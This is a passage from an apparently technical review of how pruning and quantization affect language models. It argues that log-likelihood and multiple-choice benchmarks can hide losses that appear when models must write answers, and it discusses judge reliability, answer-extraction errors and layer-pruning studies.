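| Russian | 34% | 14.0 points | 3.5 |
| Swahili | 39% | 23.5 points | 5.5 |
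| Bengali | 50% | 10.0 points | 7.5 |

### Whether the answers were really only demoted

The normalized drops account for the formats' very different starting accuracies, which make their losses in points not comparable. To test whether the wrong options were too easy to rule out, Wen and colleagues replaced them with the answers spelled most like the right one. With these options, multiple-choice accuracy fell from 85.0% to 82.1%, about as much as with the original options, and the share of answers that the model could choose but not write hardly changed (26.5% compared with 27.2%).

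They also tested whether a list of candidates helps only by showing what an answer should look like. Accuracy was 46.9% without a list, 42.2% with only the three wrong answers, and 75.8% when the list included the right one, so the improvement came from having the right answer in the list.

Even with these controls, a model could often choose correctly without understanding the question, by picking the option that appears in the passage. The wrong options, including the harder ones, are answers to other questions, so most of them probably don't appear there. Wrong options taken from the same passage would be a better test.

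The experiment also gives only limited evidence that pruning doesn't erase knowledge. The passage in the prompt contains the answer, so the experiment tests reading more than recall. Words from the passage are likely to rank high anyway, and a high rank for the first token doesn't show that the model could complete the answer. The same pruning might erase facts that a model has to remember.

Some answers counted as lost after pruning may still be correct. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the dense model wrote "Around 1427" and the pruned one "the 15th century". Both can be true, but only the first matches the reference. The instruction to answer in a few words was in English for every language, and a model that replied in English to a Swahili question would also usually fail the match. A solved example in Swahili shows which language and style to use, which could explain part of its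 large effect. Wen and colleagues accept that the example may have clarified the format.

The effect is much weaker in English, the language of most compression benchmarks. Accuracy in open generation fell by only 1.1 points, although the compressed model could still choose but no longer write 12% of the answers that the dense model had got right in both formats. Gains on other questions almost certainly offset most of those losses, as they do in ordinary flips. The 12% figure leaves out these gains because it covers only questions that the dense model got right.

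Model size also matters. In a series of Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the 8B and 14B models clearly lost more in writing than in choosing. The smaller ones lost at least as much in multiple choice, so the damage was visible in their benchmark scores. The pattern also appeared in Mistral-7B-Instruct and the small Phi-3-mini, where 39% and 50% of the answers became choose-only. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Wanda pruning at high sparsity, so it provides little basis for conclusions about quantization.

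### Removing whole layers

Layer pruning produces a similar contrast. In *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and ran MMLU in two log-likelihood formats and one written format. The log-likelihood scores dropped mainly when an early layer was missing, while the written scores also dropped substantially for many middle and late layers. Song and colleagues conclude that log-likelihood tests greatly understate the damage. That is true for anyone who needs written answers, but the scores would look the same if pruning left the model's knowledge intact and only kept it from stating answers in the expected form.

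Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and then trained them on answers written by the original models. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B kept 90% of its original score on seven harness benchmarks but 63% on four tests of mathematics, programming and summarization that required written answers. Guessing inflates the first figure, because it would give an average of 32.1% on the seven benchmarks. The model's average fell from about 64.0% to 58.8%, so it kept 84% of its lead over guessing, which is still well above 63%.

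Scores fell more on some written tasks than on others. The recovered Qwen2.5-7B kept 86% of its summarization score but only 33% of its GSM8K score. *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) also found that removing even a few layers can ruin long written reasoning while scores on knowledge tests stay stable.

An arithmetic experiment by Shrestha and colleagues helps separate a model's skill at arithmetic from its ability to write out an answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B problems such as (7 + 5) − 6, whose answers are single digits. In one version, the model was correct if the right digit was its most probable next token. In the other, it wrote its answer freely.

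| Qwen2.5-7B | Most probable token | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96% | 80% |
| After removing seven layers | 37% | 22% |
| After further training | 74% | 59% |

Here the model's score fell a lot even when it had to produce only one token. After further training, its score was 77% of the original in the one-token version and 74% in the written one. Its arithmetic had deteriorated, and the change of format made little difference. This is evidence that not every failed written answer is a demotion, and it shows that probability-based scoring can detect such damage when the questions require the damaged skill. HellaSwag and PIQA contain little arithmetic, so they can't show its loss in any format.

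Poor answer extraction doesn't explain the GSM8K loss either. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol classified 100 wrong answers from the original Qwen model and 100 from the recovered one. It attributed 18 of the original model's errors and 6 of the recovered model's to extraction or formatting. Given each model's error rate, that is about 2% and 4% of all their answers, while their scores differed by 60 points.

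At extreme sparsity, a model can still write well-formed answers that are wrong. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B-Base's score on GSM8K fell from 87.6% to 28.1% after the model lost 70% of its weights. The pruned model still wrote tidy arithmetic but left out a step of the problem.

### Written answers scored by a judge

String matching works only for short answers, so researchers often have another language model judge longer ones. In *Damage Predicts Recovery*, Ye, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested compressed models on financial tasks in two ways. They scored classification, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative, by the log-probabilities of the labels. For questions about figures in company reports, the model wrote out its reasoning, and the judge accepted equivalent forms such as 0.146 and 14.6%. The second group of tasks also included a multiple-choice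 finance exam on which the model reasoned before choosing an answer.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Loss in classification | Loss in written numerical answers |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | −0.2 points | 0.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 1.3 points | 1.7 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 0.7 points | 5.5 |
| SparseGPT, 50% | 13.6 points | 18.3 |
| Wanda, 4:8 pattern | 18.9 points | 40.8 |

As the GPTQ row shows, a researcher who ran only the classification tasks would report almost no loss from quantization and miss the larger loss on the written tasks. But the two groups of tasks differ in content as well as format, because the written tasks also require calculation. Classification scores also include lucky guesses, so after accounting for guessing, SparseGPT may have caused about the same proportional loss in both groups.

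The judge was fairly reliable. An author labeled 504 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts, which matched 91.4% of the labels after weighting. Scores from a second judge were 4 to 15 points higher, but every significant effect of calibration data had the same direction.

Formatting again explains few of the errors. Ye and colleagues sorted by hand 1,131 errors that GPTQ or SparseGPT had introduced on two of the numerical tests. Only 32 were format errors, while 433 were reasoning errors and 325 were arithmetic errors. Pruning also caused a failure that log-likelihood scoring can't detect. The dense models typically reached the 2,048-token limit on fewer than 4% of questions, but the most damaged pruned model reached it on about 45%, usually because it repeated itself or strayed off topic without giving an answer.

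Kaplan designed a test that measures the noise in its own ratings. The original model answers each of 220 prompts twice, and the compressed model answers once. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, rates every response from 1 to 7 without being told which model wrote it. The result is the compressed model's rating minus the average of the original's two. The original's two ratings differ only by chance, so their spread shows how much noise to expect. Kaplan set an equivalence margin of 0.3 points in advance.

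| Version | All prompts | English prose | Code | Chinese prose | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | +0.01 | +0.09 | −0.06 | −0.16 | +0.24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 3-bit | −0.70 | −0.46 | −0.84 | −0.91 | −1.11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit | −0.10 | −0.11 | −0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3-bit | −1.84 | −1.49 | −3.11 | −2.02 | −1.86 |

Over all prompts, both 4-bit models were equivalent to their originals, which is good evidence that mild quantization can leave written answers intact. Kaplan also claims equivalence for Chinese alone, but with 40 prompts the 95% interval for Qwen runs from −0.42 to +0.10, so a loss larger than the margin remains possible. The 3-bit results apply only to HQQ, a quantizer that uses no calibration data. The test included no pruned models.

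Most of the noise in the scores came from variation in the models' responses. Rating the same Qwen response twice changed the score by about 0.26 points, while rating a new response from the same model changed it by 0.94. When the original Qwen model attempted 40 hard problems twice, its two answers were both right or both wrong on only 31. A test with one attempt per question can therefore show a difference between the original and compressed models even if compression had no effect.

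The size of the measured loss also depends on which model acts as judge. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), three models rated the trustworthiness of explanations by Qwen2.5-7B before and after 4-bit GPTQ. The average rating from GPT-OSS-120B fell from 4.67 to 4.00, while the average from Gemma3-27B fell only from 3.67 to 3.53.

### When software misses the answer

Tests of written answers can go wrong even when they are simple enough to score without a judge. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*, present AuditKIT, a library that combines benchmarks, judges and speed measurements. They demonstrated it by giving 100 BoolQ questions to the base model Llama-3.2-3B and to three pruned copies that someone else had published. They reported each copy's score as a share of the base model's score, which they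 did not keep.

If each of the 100 answers was either right or wrong, the dense model must have got 73 right, because no other number produces all three ratios.

| Pruning level | Share of dense score | Implied right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.41 | 30 |
| 40% | 0.73 | 53 |
| 60% | 0.63 | 46 |

Retention doesn't fall steadily with pruning, and the most lightly pruned copy did worst. Chance could explain why 40% beat 60%, since a gap of 7 questions is only about one standard error. But chance can't explain the score of 30, because random guessing would score about 50 on BoolQ, and even always answering "no" would score about 38.

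The most likely cause is how the software extracted answers. The models could write only eight tokens, and the software accepted only replies that began with "yes" or "no", so a reply such as "The answer is yes" would have counted as wrong. The copies may also have received different amounts of training after pruning. Either way, the results don't show that removing more of the model improved its reading.

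Arora and colleagues show how large extraction errors can be in another demonstration, which involved no compression. Llama-2-13B-chat labeled the sentiment of 100 sentences and scored 58% when the software required an exact match. When the software instead searched the replies for the label, the score rose to 91%. That 33-point difference is larger than most losses from compression.

### The case for keeping log-likelihood tests

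Comparing the log-likelihoods of "yes" and "no" would have given an answer to every BoolQ question. Ye and colleagues chose label probabilities for classification so that a damaged model could not lose points for formatting alone. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) describes generation-based evaluations as noisy and heavily dependent on the exact prompt, and uses log-likelihood scoring to check them.

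Log-likelihood tests also need much less compute, since a model has to generate a written answer one token at a time and a second model may have to judge it. They are more repeatable, as the reruns by Kübler and colleagues showed, and they work on the base models that many pruning papers test.

These are good reasons to keep the tests for comparing methods and finding badly damaged models, but they don't justify the claim that a pruned model can still answer users' questions. To support that claim, researchers need to have the dense and compressed models write answers to the same questions, with several attempts each if the answers involve randomness. They should count missing, unreadable and endless answers as failures, but report each type separately so that readers can tell a formatting problem from lost ability. This doesn't have to take much compute. Wen and colleagues limited each answer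 to 32 tokens.
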